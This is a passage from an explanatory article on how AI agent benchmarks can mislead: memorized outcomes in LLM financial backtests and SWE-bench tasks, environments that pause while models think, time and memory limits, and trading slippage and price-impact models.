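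The size of this effect depends on how closely the two sets of estimates agree. Let R be the estimate from the original text and A the one from the disguised text, both scaled to the same mean and variance, with a correlation of ρ. If A contains nothing useful that R lacks, then

slope of the outcome on A = ρ × slope of the outcome on R.

With ρ = 0.8, the disguise weakens the relationship by 20% even if the model has memorized nothing. A tester who attributed the whole loss to memory would overestimate look-ahead bias.

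Disguising test data can also fail to remove the advantage a model gets from memory. *MemTrial* (2026) tests agents that divide money among asset classes. When gpt-4.1-mini received data without dates, it outperformed an equal split by 0.13 percentage points per month before its training cutoff and underperformed it by 0.10 points after. With the dates shown, it outperformed by 0.08 points before the cutoff and underperformed by 0.08 points after.

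### Changing only the date

A more precise test keeps the data the same and changes the date. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave 15 models monthly snapshots of US economic data, limited to figures published by then, and asked each for eight trading hypotheses with a predicted direction. The main measure is the gap between the share of bearish predictions in 11 crisis months, such as October 2008, and the share in the 36 months of three calm years. The date effect is the change in this gap when the model sees the date:

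date effect = gap(date shown) − gap(date hidden).

In another condition, Jia moved each date by 66 months but left the data unchanged. The predictions should turn bearish in the real crisis months if they depend on the data, or in the months falsely dated to crises if they depend on what the model remembers about a date. The false-date effect is the gap calculated with the false dates minus the gap calculated with the true ones.

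Jia also gave models only the date, asked for each month's outcome, and counted how often the recalled direction was right. The measured cutoff is the last month for which a model named a direction in more than 10% of repeated answers, instead of saying that it did not know.

| Model | Date effect, in points | False-date effect, in points | Recalled direction correct | Measured cutoff | Developer's cutoff |
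|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +38.3 | +49.5 | 69% | October 2024 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | +21.5 | +16.1 | 100% | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +16.7 | +24.2 | 98% | May 2024 | January 2025 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +14.4 | +18.7 | 74% | September 2025 | August 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.7 | +0.8 | 68% | December 2023 | December 2023 |

Llama 3.1 70B recalled outcomes better than chance, but its predictions did not depend on the date, so a model can remember the past without using it in a given task. Better-than-chance recall and dependence on the date were both statistically significant in all six models from 2026, in four of the five from 2025, and in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure the date effect. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) found a similar dependence on the date in economic forecasts. Given the same data as of 15 May 2021, every model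 forecast higher growth with the real date than with a false one.

The date effect includes knowledge available at the time as well as hindsight. An investor in October 2008 knew that Lehman Brothers had failed, so a model can legitimately recall this from the date. The effect can also understate hindsight, because some models can work out a hidden date. GPT-5.5 named the correct year for every undated snapshot from before its cutoff. Jia therefore treats estimates based on hidden dates as lower bounds.

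### Asking for recall and relating it to skill

Gao and colleagues repeated their question about Kodak for tens of thousands of other combinations of company and date. The model had to answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and they defined its lookahead propensity as

LAP = P(up) + P(down).

For dates from 2012 to 2023, LAP was at least 0.95 in about 23% of cases, and in about 42% the model put almost all the probability on "unknown". In 7,806 cases from 2024, LAP never reached 0.0001. The recalled direction alone predicted returns where LAP was high, but not where it was low.

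A model with a high LAP can still recall the wrong answer. Three small Llama models in Jia's test often gave a direction, but it was right only 43% to 50% of the time, no better than guessing. LAP can also be low when the model has memorized the answer, since a headline might prompt a memory that a bare date does not.

To test whether the model uses its memory, Gao and colleagues write its forecast as

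forecast = μ(X) + γLε,

where μ(X) is the best forecast from the headline, ε is the part of the return that nobody could have predicted, L is how much of the outcome the model has memorized and γ is how far memory enters its forecasts. The expected squared error is then proportional to (1 − γL)². With L = 1 and γ = 0.5, it is only a quarter of what an honest forecaster would achieve.

If γ is above zero, the model's labels should predict returns better where LAP is high. Gao and colleagues therefore estimated

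return = φS + ηLAP + δ(S × LAP) + other terms,

where S is the headline's label: −1, 0 or +1. They found φ = 0.141 and δ = 0.162. A label one step better thus went with a return 0.141 points higher if the model remembered nothing, and 0.303 points higher if it was sure that it remembered. In a separate test, in which the model forecast companies' investment from transcripts of their calls with investors, δ was also positive.

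This pattern could arise without memorization. Dramatic news, such as Kodak's loan, moves prices sharply and gets heavy press coverage. The model will remember those days better, and a "good" label will also go with a larger return on them, even if the model judged the headline on its merits. As memorization would predict, the extra effect was not statistically significant in 2024, but LAP was almost constant at zero that year, so the regression could hardly have detected an effect. The test also gives only the sign of γ. *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) notes that how much of the apparent skill comes from contamination remains an open question.

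### Subtracting the memory

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to remove the effect of memory while the model writes its answer. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model on two prompts. One contains the financial data, and the other contains only the stock, the date, the task and an instruction designed to bring out what the model remembers. Each run gives every possible next word a score, and FinCAD combines the two:

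corrected score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory.

Suppose "buy" scores 2 and "sell" scores 1 when the model sees the data, which gives a 73% chance of choosing "buy" over "sell". From memory alone, the scores are 3 and 0. With α = 0.5, both corrected scores are 1.5, and the chance of "buy" falls to 50%. FinCAD sets α separately for each stock and date. It subtracts more when the model is unusually confident about that date, so the correction should mostly preserve a general belief that Nvidia is a good company.

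Li and colleagues had five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters trade five well-known stocks, starting each account with $100,000. Over 2010–2020, Qwen2.5-14B's Nvidia account grew to $1,089,000 without the correction, but only to $237,000 with it. Across the five stocks, the correction lowered the final value by an average of 45.4% for Qwen2.5-14B and 19.1% for Phi-4. In 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, the correction left all of Phi-4's accounts unchanged and slightly raised two of Qwen2.5-14B's.

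These reductions do not measure how much the models had gained from memory. Even without the correction, Qwen2.5-14B did worse than buying and holding on all five stocks from 2010 to 2020. The subtraction may also damage sound reasoning. At a fixed strength, it lowered DeepSeek-7B's score on a test of school mathematics by 21.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects exactly.

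The researchers also ranked 11 models by their Sharpe ratios when trading an S&P 500 index fund, and compared the rankings for 2010–2020 with those for 2025. The average rank correlation was 0.779 without correction and 0.846 with FinCAD. Hiding names lowered it to 0.547, and telling the models to ignore later knowledge lowered it to 0.482. FinCAD's gain could easily be due to chance, because each result comes from one run and there is only one later year. But the uncorrected correlation suggests that memorized outcomes can inflate models' scores without greatly changing their ranking.

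Another approach is to train the model to ignore later events. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% across three prediction tasks. The training penalizes claims about later events, so it may not affect memories that influence a forecast without appearing in the model's reasoning.

### Coding tasks from the training data

There are other cases like GPT-5.2's recall of the `edit_only` parameter. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts divide the description of each SWE-bench Verified task into pieces, from broad to specific. A model first received the task's identifier and a few broad pieces, without the code, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts checked its answer for correct details that the prompt had not yet revealed. They then gave it another piece or asked for something more concrete.

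Every model showed clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks. In more than 18%, the model recalled specific lines of the fix or details of the tests. The 18% figure is more convincing, because a model that knows a project well may be able to guess which file contains a bug.

Chen and colleagues then disguised the code to find out how much familiarity with it helps. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered definitions, and rewrote the code near each bug without changing what it did.

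| Model | Original, pass@1 | Disguised, pass@1 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, and rewording the description lowered them by at most 2.0. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

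As with company names, the disguise may remove useful knowledge as well as memorized answers. To check whether the disguise simply makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their view that familiarity explains the earlier losses, but a pass rate from 110 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 points.

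Knowing a project also helps with real work on it. The original score may be reasonable for an agent that will maintain Django, except where it reflects memorized fixes. The disguised score is probably a better guide for a company whose private code the model has never seen.

### Keeping outcomes out of the training text

A model trained only on text from before the test period cannot have memorized what happened in that period. But language models are expensive to train, and testing an earlier period may require another model with an earlier cutoff. Such models can be large. Pitinf-Large has more than 500 billion parameters, while one that Gao and colleagues cite has 4 billion. Even so, the results apply to the specially trained model, which may not be the one people intend to use.

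Testers can keep the model they intended to test if they use a synthetic world, because the model can't remember invented companies, news and prices from training. They can also draw the outcome at random after the agent has decided. However, the designer has to specify how news affects prices. An agent that relies on a real pattern missing from the simulation will score too low, and one that exploits an unrealistic pattern will score too high.

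Tasks created after the training cutoff use both the intended model and real events, but such tasks are usually few. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√Y, where Y is the number of years of daily returns, so it is about 1.4 after six months. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 could easily produce a measured ratio anywhere from −1.8 to 3.8.

Newer models also leave fewer tasks that postdate their training data. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, point out that events last year's models had to predict are in the training data of this year's models. Only one of the ten short periods in which Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tested Step-3.5-Flash was entirely after the model's training cutoff.

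A model's training cutoff may be uncertain. Of the seven models in Jia's test with an official cutoff from the developer, five had an earlier measured cutoff, by up to eight months. GPT-5.4-mini's measured cutoff was a month later than its official one. The measured cutoffs, available for 12 models, spanned 22 months, so one calendar date cannot separate past from future for all of them.

A wrong cutoff can make a model's memory look like skill at inferring dates from data. Jia initially treated February 2025 to June 2026 as the future for every model. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a year for 16 undated snapshots from this period and was right on 11. But its measured cutoff was October 2025, so its training data may have covered nine of the 17 months. In the remaining months, it was right in 3 of 8. A cautious tester would start from the later of the developer's cutoff and the measured one, and ask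 the model about the outcomes of the chosen tasks before using them.

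## Environments that wait while the agent thinks

A paused environment distorts a test because the agent's information never goes out of date. The harness sends the model a description of the environment, and nothing changes until the model replies. The agent can think for a second or an hour and still act on the state it saw. This differs from look-ahead bias, where the agent has information it should not have yet. According to *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), most benchmarks for web agents, customer support, coding and text games pause the environment this way.

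Pausing the environment while the agent thinks is harmless if the real environment would have stayed the same. A spreadsheet that nobody else is editing looks the same ten minutes later. But concert tickets sell out and auctions close, and in such tasks a pause removes the penalty for slow thinking. It can also change which of two agents looks better.

### Response latency and action age

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, distinguish two delays. Both start when the agent observes the environment:

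response latency = time of response − time of observation

action age = time of effect − time of observation.

Action age increases if a chosen action has to wait before it takes effect. In one version of the game Snake, the snake moves 1.5 times per second, so each step of the game, or tick, lasts 667 milliseconds. In one recorded game, the model saw the board at tick 201 and decided to turn left, which was safe then, but its response took 824 milliseconds. By that time the snake had moved another square down, so it turned from a different square and hit a deadly decoy at tick 203.

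If the observation coincides with a tick and actions take effect only on ticks, then

action age = τ × ⌈L / τ⌉,

where τ is the length of a tick, L is the response latency and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. A latency of 824 milliseconds thus becomes an action age of two ticks, or about 1,333 milliseconds. Under this rule, cutting the latency from 1,300 to 700 milliseconds would make no difference, but cutting it from 700 to 600 would halve the action age. In a paused game, the turn would have applied to the board that the model saw, and the snake would have survived.

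An action's age matters more when the observed state goes out of date quickly. A delay of 824 milliseconds can end a game of Snake but make no difference when booking a flight for next month. In markets, prices can move before a delayed order fills.

### The same games on four clocks

Pan and colleagues built RealtimeBench to measure how pausing the environment affects scores. It contains 180 tasks, 30 in each of six types of game: Mario, Snake, Tetris, Temple (avoiding obstacles while running), River (steering and shooting) and Bird (flapping through gaps between pipes). The researchers reserved ten tasks of each type for the final test. While the model computes, the game continues under the model's last command.

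The score for a game is

q = 100 × min(p / R, 1),

where p is the furthest progress the agent made and R is a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake. A score of 100 means reaching the target and does not always mean winning.

The main comparison is a paired switch test with two models. GPT-6.1-sol is a language model that reasons before it answers and took 19 seconds per response on average. Jev is a decision model, which picks from a list of options without writing text, and took about half a second. Both played the same test tasks with the game paused during each response, and also with it running at normal (live) speed, 1.5 times that speed, and twice that speed. The table shows the paused and live scores.

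| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.20 | 6.20 | 29.31 | 21.78 |
| Snake | 42.71 | 0.12 | 39.65 | 14.98 |
| Tetris | 57.08 | 0.00 | 26.65 | 17.73 |
| Temple | 43.91 | 0.63 | 25.70 | 10.86 |
| River | 38.00 | 0.10 | 41.59 | 8.63 |
| Bird | 33.20 | 2.00 | 6.93 | 7.07 |
| Average | 43.85 | 1.51 | 28.31 | 13.51 |

GPT-6.1-sol won five of the six games when they paused while it thought and none when they kept running. In Snake, its scores correspond to about 36 pieces of food per game when paused and one piece in ten games when live. Its median response took 14 seconds, during which the live snake makes 21 moves. Its live average across the games was already close to zero, so speeding them up hardly changed it. Jev's average fell to 10.9 at 1.5 times the live speed and to 6.6 at double speed.

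Jev's score in Bird did not drop when the game ran in real time. The agent chooses a schedule of flaps in advance, and the schedule keeps running while the model prepares the next one. Pan and colleagues suggest that this made Bird less sensitive to delay, though they did not test the explanation separately. The scores are also so low that a difference of 0.14 means little.

Speed alone was not enough for a high score on the live clock. The fastest of the 13 models, JevK5 4B, responded in a quarter of a second and averaged 7.42. StartLux 27B took 0.82 seconds and had the best average, 16.62.

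These games were chosen because they penalize delay, so the drop from 43.85 to 1.51 is weak evidence of how much a pause inflates scores on office work or programming. GPT-6.1-sol was also tested at only one reasoning setting, and it might have scored higher on the live clock at a lower one. Live scores also depend on the game speed the designers chose, which for Temple was 30% to 70% of the original.

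A slow model can still contribute to a fast game if it thinks beforehand. In a second experiment, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures on practice tasks, tested corrections in paused copies of the games, and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. Jev's average score on the live test tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19 without any help from the slower model during play. A high score in paused games may therefore be a reasonable guide to a model's usefulness as a planner or teacher, even where it poorly predicts how the model would perform when controlling a live game itself.

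### Charging time per token

When a test runs in real time, on a wall clock, the score depends on the computers running the model as well as on the model itself. The same model can score higher after its provider buys faster hardware, or lower when its provider's servers are busy. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a token clock in its Real-Time Reasoning Gym. The environment moves forward one step each time the model generates a fixed number of tokens (words or word fragments), whether or not it has finished thinking. If no action is ready, the environment applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

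They used this clock to compare ways of building an agent from two DeepSeek models in three games. The planning agent, which reasons at length and then carries out a series of moves, scored 0.92 out of 1 when each step of the game allowed 32,000 tokens, but 0.05 when it allowed 4,000. A reactive agent with a cap on its reasoning kept up at every speed, but fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. An agent that ran both kinds of reasoning in parallel fell less than the planning agent under time pressure, from 0.90 to 0.58, and less than the reactive agent as the games became harder, from 0.88 to 0.50.

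To check the token clock against real time, Wen and colleagues fitted a straight line to their recorded runs:

total time in seconds = 0.0473 × tokens + 334.55.

A linear fit to token count explained 99.86% of the variation in running time. At 0.0473 seconds per token, a step of 8,000 tokens takes over six minutes, so the "real-time" games in these experiments run much slower than an arcade game. The parallel agent also came first in all three games when the comparison was repeated with a wall clock and six-minute steps.

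The close fit holds for DeepSeek's models on DeepSeek's servers, but one rate may not suit every model. Wen and colleagues warn that comparisons between models may be unfair, partly because models divide text into tokens differently.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench* (a different benchmark from RealtimeBench), did compare models this way, on 20 games and 30 web tasks. Their agents receive a screenshot once per simulated second. On the token clock, an action takes effect after a delay of

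Δt = n / (B × f),

where n is the number of tokens the model generated, B is the number of tokens charged per screenshot interval and f is the number of screenshots per second. With their main settings of B = 64 and f = 1, a model that writes 640 tokens acts ten seconds later.

One of their examples shows how far the two clocks can differ. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash had ten seconds to make a move but kept rechecking coordinates. It generated 1,501 tokens in 12.52 seconds and ran out of time. The token clock would have counted 23.5 seconds (1,501 / 64). Gemini generated about 120 tokens per second, compared with about 21 for the DeepSeek models in Wen and colleagues' fit. A token clock deliberately ignores that difference, although it would matter a great deal to users.

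The table shows the share of tasks that six models completed at low reasoning effort. The wall-clock figures are averages of three runs. The other figures appear to come from single runs of 50 tasks, so each has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

| Model | Paused | Token clock | Wall clock | Average latency, wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 44% | 15.3% | 3.7 s |
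| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 54% | 27.3% | 2.7 s |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 24% | 13.3% | 5.0 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 34% | 18.0% | 4.5 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22% | 2% | 13.3% | 3.3 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16% | 22% | 15.3% | 1.6 s |

On the paused clock, Claude Opus 5 completed almost four times as many tasks as GPT-Realtime-2, a model built for live conversation, but the two tied on the wall clock. Claude was well ahead again on the token clock, which suggests that much of GPT-Realtime-2's advantage in live use came from how quickly OpenAI's servers returned its answers.

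Results under a token clock depend heavily on the chosen rate. When Tang and colleagues raised the rate from 64 to 128 tokens per second, Kimi K3's score rose from 24% to 58%, and it moved from fourth place to a tie for first with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A tester who uses a token clock should therefore report results at several rates.

The two clocks suit different purposes. The wall clock measures how a deployed product would have performed on the day of the test. The token clock measures whether a model reasons less when time is short, and it provides repeatable conditions for comparing two harnesses that use the same model. However, the token clock leaves out the time spent reading the prompt, processing images and sending data over the network, which can be most of the delay when answers are short. It also cannot time decision models that report no output tokens, so Tang and colleagues had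 to exclude them from this comparison.

As a compromise, Chen and colleagues move some of System1-Arena's driving, drone and video-game environments forward by each model's measured median latency at every decision. This removes random variation between runs, but also the occasional long delay. In Pan and colleagues' Mario tasks, for example, the model MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed had a median latency of 0.88 seconds, but one response in twenty took 13.64 seconds or longer.

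### More thinking under time pressure

Pausing the environment also hides the delay caused by higher reasoning effort. When Tang and colleagues paused the environment, all six models in the table did better with high effort than with low effort. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 42% to 58%, and Claude Opus 5 from 62% to 70%.

When the tests ran in real time, high effort lowered the average score over three runs for all six models. The drop was 7.3 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 for GPT-Realtime-2 and between 2.7 and 6.7 for the other four. Tang and colleagues describe the real-time effect as mixed, but their comparison matches only the first run, in which Gemini 3.1 Flash Live happened to gain two points. A developer who relied on paused tests would have chosen high effort for all six models, and each would have scored worse in live use.

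The effect did not appear in three other models that Tang and colleagues ran at both settings on the wall clock. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each scored about a point higher with high effort. Astra also had the highest overall score, 42.7%, with an average latency of 4.0 seconds, so a good decision after four seconds often beat a worse one after two.

### Live clocks outside games

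The web tasks in Realtime-Bench are closer to what people use agents for. In one, the agent has to win an auction without bidding more than $3,600. In another, it has to stop sales for two cancelled cruises on a booking site. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped both, but 100 seconds into the task an order update reopened one of them. The agent received a screenshot of the change six seconds later, waited ten seconds and moved on, leaving the cruise open for booking. A faster model might have made the same mistake, because the agent had the information in time and did not act on it.

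Such errors are common. Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra read the records of failed wall-clock attempts, and it assigned a main cause to 2,326 of them. Thinking for too long accounted for 19.0%, acting when the agent should have waited (or the reverse) for 13.0%, and missing a change in the environment for 9.0%. The other 59% either ended unfinished for no more specific reason or failed because of ordinary mistakes, such as clicking in the wrong place. Since a single model assigned the causes, the exact shares are uncertain.

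The fastest to react do not always do best on live web tasks. Tang and colleagues also had 27 people attempt the games and web tasks. In games, the participants acted every 0.87 seconds on average and completed 72.0% of attempts, against 31.7% for the best agent. On web tasks, they completed only 7.3%, against 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The participants could read the instructions beforehand for as long as they liked, but the rules were unfamiliar, and an agent can reread a page of them in a moment. The low human score also suggests that the designers set tighter deadlines than most real websites do. The tasks show that delay can matter outside games, but they do not measure how often it does.

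WebArena and the original OSWorld, two widely used tests of web and desktop work, advance only after the agent responds. Pan and colleagues surveyed 15 test setups and found that, outside games, only Gaia2 and OSWorld 2.0 measure how delay affects results. Gaia2, a benchmark with 1,120 scenarios, uses a simulated clock and lets the environment change while the agent is thinking. OSWorld 2.0 runs only some of its tasks in real time.

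### Time and memory limits on tasks that stand still

Slow thinking can lower a score even when nothing in the environment changes, because most tests stop an agent after a fixed time. Let S(d) be the share of tasks an agent has solved by time d. A test with a time limit measures one point on this curve. The ceiling score is the level at which the curve flattens, and the operating score is its value at the longest time a user would wait.

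Suppose an agent solves 50% of its tasks within 15 minutes and 70% within eight hours. For a user who needs results in 15 minutes, the 70% score overstates the agent's usefulness. But a test with a five-minute limit, on which the agent might score 30%, would understate both its usefulness to that user and its ability.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, limits the time, memory and processors available for each task. Gupta and colleagues ran 13 commercial models on its second version with and without the time and memory limits, five times each. Removing the limits raised pass@1 by roughly 5–10%. They removed both at once, so the effects of time and memory cannot be separated. They also found that most developers publish scores obtained with the limits, but that Alibaba published Qwen scores obtained without them. Comparing the published scores directly therefore favors Qwen.

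*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of all failed attempts in version 2.1 of the benchmark ended because time ran out. The share ranged from 18% with Google's harness, Gemini CLI, to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code, although the harnesses ran different models. These shares do not show how many failures more time would have prevented, since an agent that is stuck also runs out of time. The benchmark grades whatever the agent has left behind, so an attempt that times out can still pass, and 11.8% of them did.

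Buchanan and colleagues then extended the time limits to as much as 32 times their original length. Under the original limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's harness, Codex, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. The longer limits closed most of this gap, and the gap for the smaller GPT 5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. A developer who saw only the original scores might have concluded that Terminus-2 kept the model from solving many tasks, when it mostly made the model slower. The 20-point gap still matters to users who need results quickly.

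Few attempts still timed out at the longest limit, except with small Qwen models, but every agent's success rate leveled off before it had solved all the tasks. The remaining failures show what the agents could not do in these harnesses, which the standard time limits had partly hidden.

The task writers had set the limits based on their own use, and in some cases the reference solution reached the memory or disk limit. Version 2.1 gives the reference solution and the grader at least 1.5 times the resources they need. Three tasks changed only in this way, and their pass rates rose by 11.7, 3.3 and 1.7 points. Correcting faulty instructions and graders had much larger effects on some other tasks. A time limit that the reference solution can meet may still be too short for an agent that has to find the solution first.

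### Reporting time and money per task

A tester can avoid some of these problems by reporting time and cost next to the score. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It measures time from when the agent receives the instruction until it finishes or reaches a limit, excluding computer setup and grading. It records the agent's own time separately from the time the computer takes to carry out actions, and adds up the charges for all model calls.

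Agents with the same score can differ greatly in cost and time. On 50 tasks from OSWorld, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort and GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort both scored 91.6% and took about 127 seconds per task, but Gemini cost $0.11 per task and Astra $0.71. Kimi K3 matched the score of Astra at high effort but took 4.4 times as long. The measurements were fairly stable. Over five runs at low effort, Astra averaged 89.5 seconds per task, with a standard deviation of 2.2 seconds. Time and cost still depend on the providers' servers and prices when the test is run, so a report should give the date.

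Measuring whole tasks can change conclusions drawn from single responses. The table compares two reasoning settings of Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the OSWorld tasks. The last row applies Realtime-Bench's rate of 64 tokens per second.

| Average per task | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 33.6% | 57.6% |
| Tokens generated | 1,598 | 4,125 |
| Steps | 56.0 | 32.5 |
| Measured time | 492 s | 268 s |
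| Time on a token clock | 25 s | 64 s |

At low effort, the agent wrote less but repeated failed actions, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations. Each step needs a screenshot and another call to the model, so the agent took almost twice as long. Estimating time from token counts would have made low effort look faster.

A faster computer does not always make an agent faster. Desktop tests usually take two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a new screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues cut this to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, which reduced the computer's part of each task from 12.68 to 0.34 seconds. Yet GPT-6 Astra's total time at low effort rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Screenshots now arrived before programs had reacted. The usual delay had given a "Save As" window time to appear, for example, but with the shorter delay the agent received a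 screenshot without the window and requested a new one 5.8 seconds later.

On longer tasks, the better agent may cost much more. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra at high effort scored 75.0% at $7.39 per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort scored 59.9% at $2.91. A tester does not have to decide how many points a dollar is worth, because a break-even value lets users decide for themselves. If V is the value of a fully completed task and partial results are worth a proportional share, Astra is the better choice when

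V × (0.750 − 0.599) > $7.39 − $2.91,

or when V is more than about $30. This treats a failed attempt as worthless but harmless, and puts no price on the user's waiting time. With a price of w dollars per second of waiting, the right-hand side would also include w times the difference in seconds between the two agents.

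## Slippage: the gap between the intended and the actual trade

Slippage is the difference between the price a trader assumes when deciding on a trade and the price they get. Delay is one of several causes. A backtest that ignores slippage can overstate profits even if it is free of look-ahead bias and never buys at a morning price that has already passed.

### Paper portfolios and real ones

Perold (1988), in *The Implementation Shortfall*, gave investors a measure of everything they lose between deciding on a trade and completing it. It compares two portfolios. The paper portfolio holds whatever the investor decided to hold, bought at the midpoint between bid and ask at decision time, with no costs. The real portfolio holds what the investor actually bought, at the prices actually paid. Then

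implementation shortfall = return of the paper portfolio − return of the real portfolio.

The shortfall can be large. Leinweber (2002), in *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management*, gives the example of Value Line, which published stock recommendations in a newsletter and also ran a fund that followed them. From 1979 to 1991, the paper portfolio returned 26.2% a year and the fund 16.1%. Over twelve years, $1 would grow to about $16 at the paper portfolio's rate and $6 at the fund's. The fund traded slightly after publication to avoid getting ahead of its subscribers, so part of the gap probably came from price rises that the subscribers had caused.

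For a single purchase, the shortfall splits into two parts. Suppose an investor decides to buy Q shares at a midpoint price of p₀ but gets only q of them, at an average price of p̄ and with fees of F. If the price at the end of the period is p₁, the shortfall in dollars is

[q(p̄ − p₀) + F] + (Q − q)(p₁ − p₀).

The part in square brackets is the trading cost, which is slippage on the filled shares plus fees. The rest is the opportunity cost of the shares the investor wanted but did not get.

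For example, an investor orders 1,000 shares at $100.00. The investor gets 800 of them at an average of $100.20 and pays $8 in fees, so the trading cost is $168. If the stock then rises to $103, the 200 missing shares would have earned $600, so the total shortfall is $768. If it falls to $98 instead, missing those shares saves $400, so the real portfolio does $232 better than the paper one. A record of completed trades would show a cost of $168 in both cases.

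Leinweber points out that the true cost of a trade cannot be measured, because it depends on what the price would have been if the investor had not traded. The shortfall includes price movements that would have happened anyway. Over many trades, these movements should roughly cancel out if the price is as likely to rise as to fall while an order waits. But they will not cancel out for an agent that buys on good news, because other traders are buying on the same news and the price tends to rise before the agent's order fills.

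### How an order moves the price

A small order that has to fill at once costs about half the spread per share. A large buy order costs more per share because only a limited number of shares are for sale at the ask. Once the buyer has taken those, the next shares cost more, and other traders may raise their prices because they suspect the buyer knows something. The price increase caused by the order is called price impact. If too few shares are available at an acceptable price, only part of the order fills.

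The simplest rule for price impact is linear, so that an order twice as large moves the price twice as far. This is the result of a well-known model by the economist Albert Kyle, published in 1985. Measurements usually fit a square-root rule better:

I = c × σ × √(Q / V),

where I is the price change as a fraction of the price, σ is the stock's daily volatility, Q is the size of the order, V is the day's trading volume and c is a constant. Under this rule, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far, so its total cost is 8 times as high. Under the linear rule, it would be 16 times as high.

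*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) tested the rule on 178 days of trading in Apple shares. Traders usually split a large order into many small ones, and the exchange's public data do not show which small orders belong together, so the researchers reconstructed the large orders. The square-root rule fitted clearly better than a linear one. They estimated c at 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias in the reconstruction. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) found exponents close to one half for every stock it examined on the Tokyo Stock Exchange.

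*Co-impact* (2018) analyzed trades by institutions and found that the rule held fairly well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of volume but broke down for smaller ones. The paper attributes this to investors who trade in the same direction at the same time, sometimes because their orders come from the same final investor. The price then moves with their combined order, so even a tiny order appears to have a noticeable impact.

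### A fill price and a worked order

To turn these costs into a backtest result, a simulator needs a formula for the price at which each order fills. In the experiment on Sharpe rankings described earlier, Xue uses

fill price = closing price × (1 ± [spread / 2 + s₀ + κ × q / V + λ × v]),

with a plus sign for purchases and a minus sign for sales. Here s₀ is a fixed base slippage, κ sets the strength of a linear price impact, q / V is the order's share of trading volume, and v is the difference between the period's highest and lowest price, divided by the closing price. The term λ × v makes trading more expensive when prices are moving a lot. The simulator charges the commission separately.

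The table applies the formula to a purchase of $100,000 with a spread of 20 basis points, a base slippage of 2, a commission of 1, κ = 0.15 and λ = 0.1. The stock's price range during the period is 2%, so the volatility charge is 20 basis points.

| Cost in basis points | Order is 5% of volume | Order is 0.1% of volume |
|---|---|---|
| Half the spread | 10 | 10 |
| Base slippage | 2 | 2 |
| Price impact | 75 | 1.5 |
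| Volatility charge | 20 | 20 |
| Commission | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 108 | 34.5 |
| Total in dollars | $1,080 | $345 |

The larger order's price impact depends heavily on the linear rule. For a stock with a daily volatility of 1%, the square-root rule with the two estimates of c for Apple gives an impact of 8 to 15 basis points for an order of 5% of volume, and 1 to 2 basis points for an order of 0.1%. The two rules give similar impacts for the small order, but the linear rule gives an impact five to ten times as high for the large one. Xue describes the settings as stress tests and does not claim that they match the costs in any particular market.

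Xue's simulator also caps each order at a share of the period's volume and cancels the rest. If the stock trades at $100, the order in the middle column is for 1,000 shares out of a volume of 20,000. With a cap of 1%, only 200 shares fill. The price impact drops to 15 basis points, and the trading costs are $96. But if the stock then rises by 3%, the investor misses a gain of $2,400 on the other 800 shares. A backtest that reported only slippage would show the cap as a saving because it would leave out the missed gain.

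### How much execution changes returns and rankings

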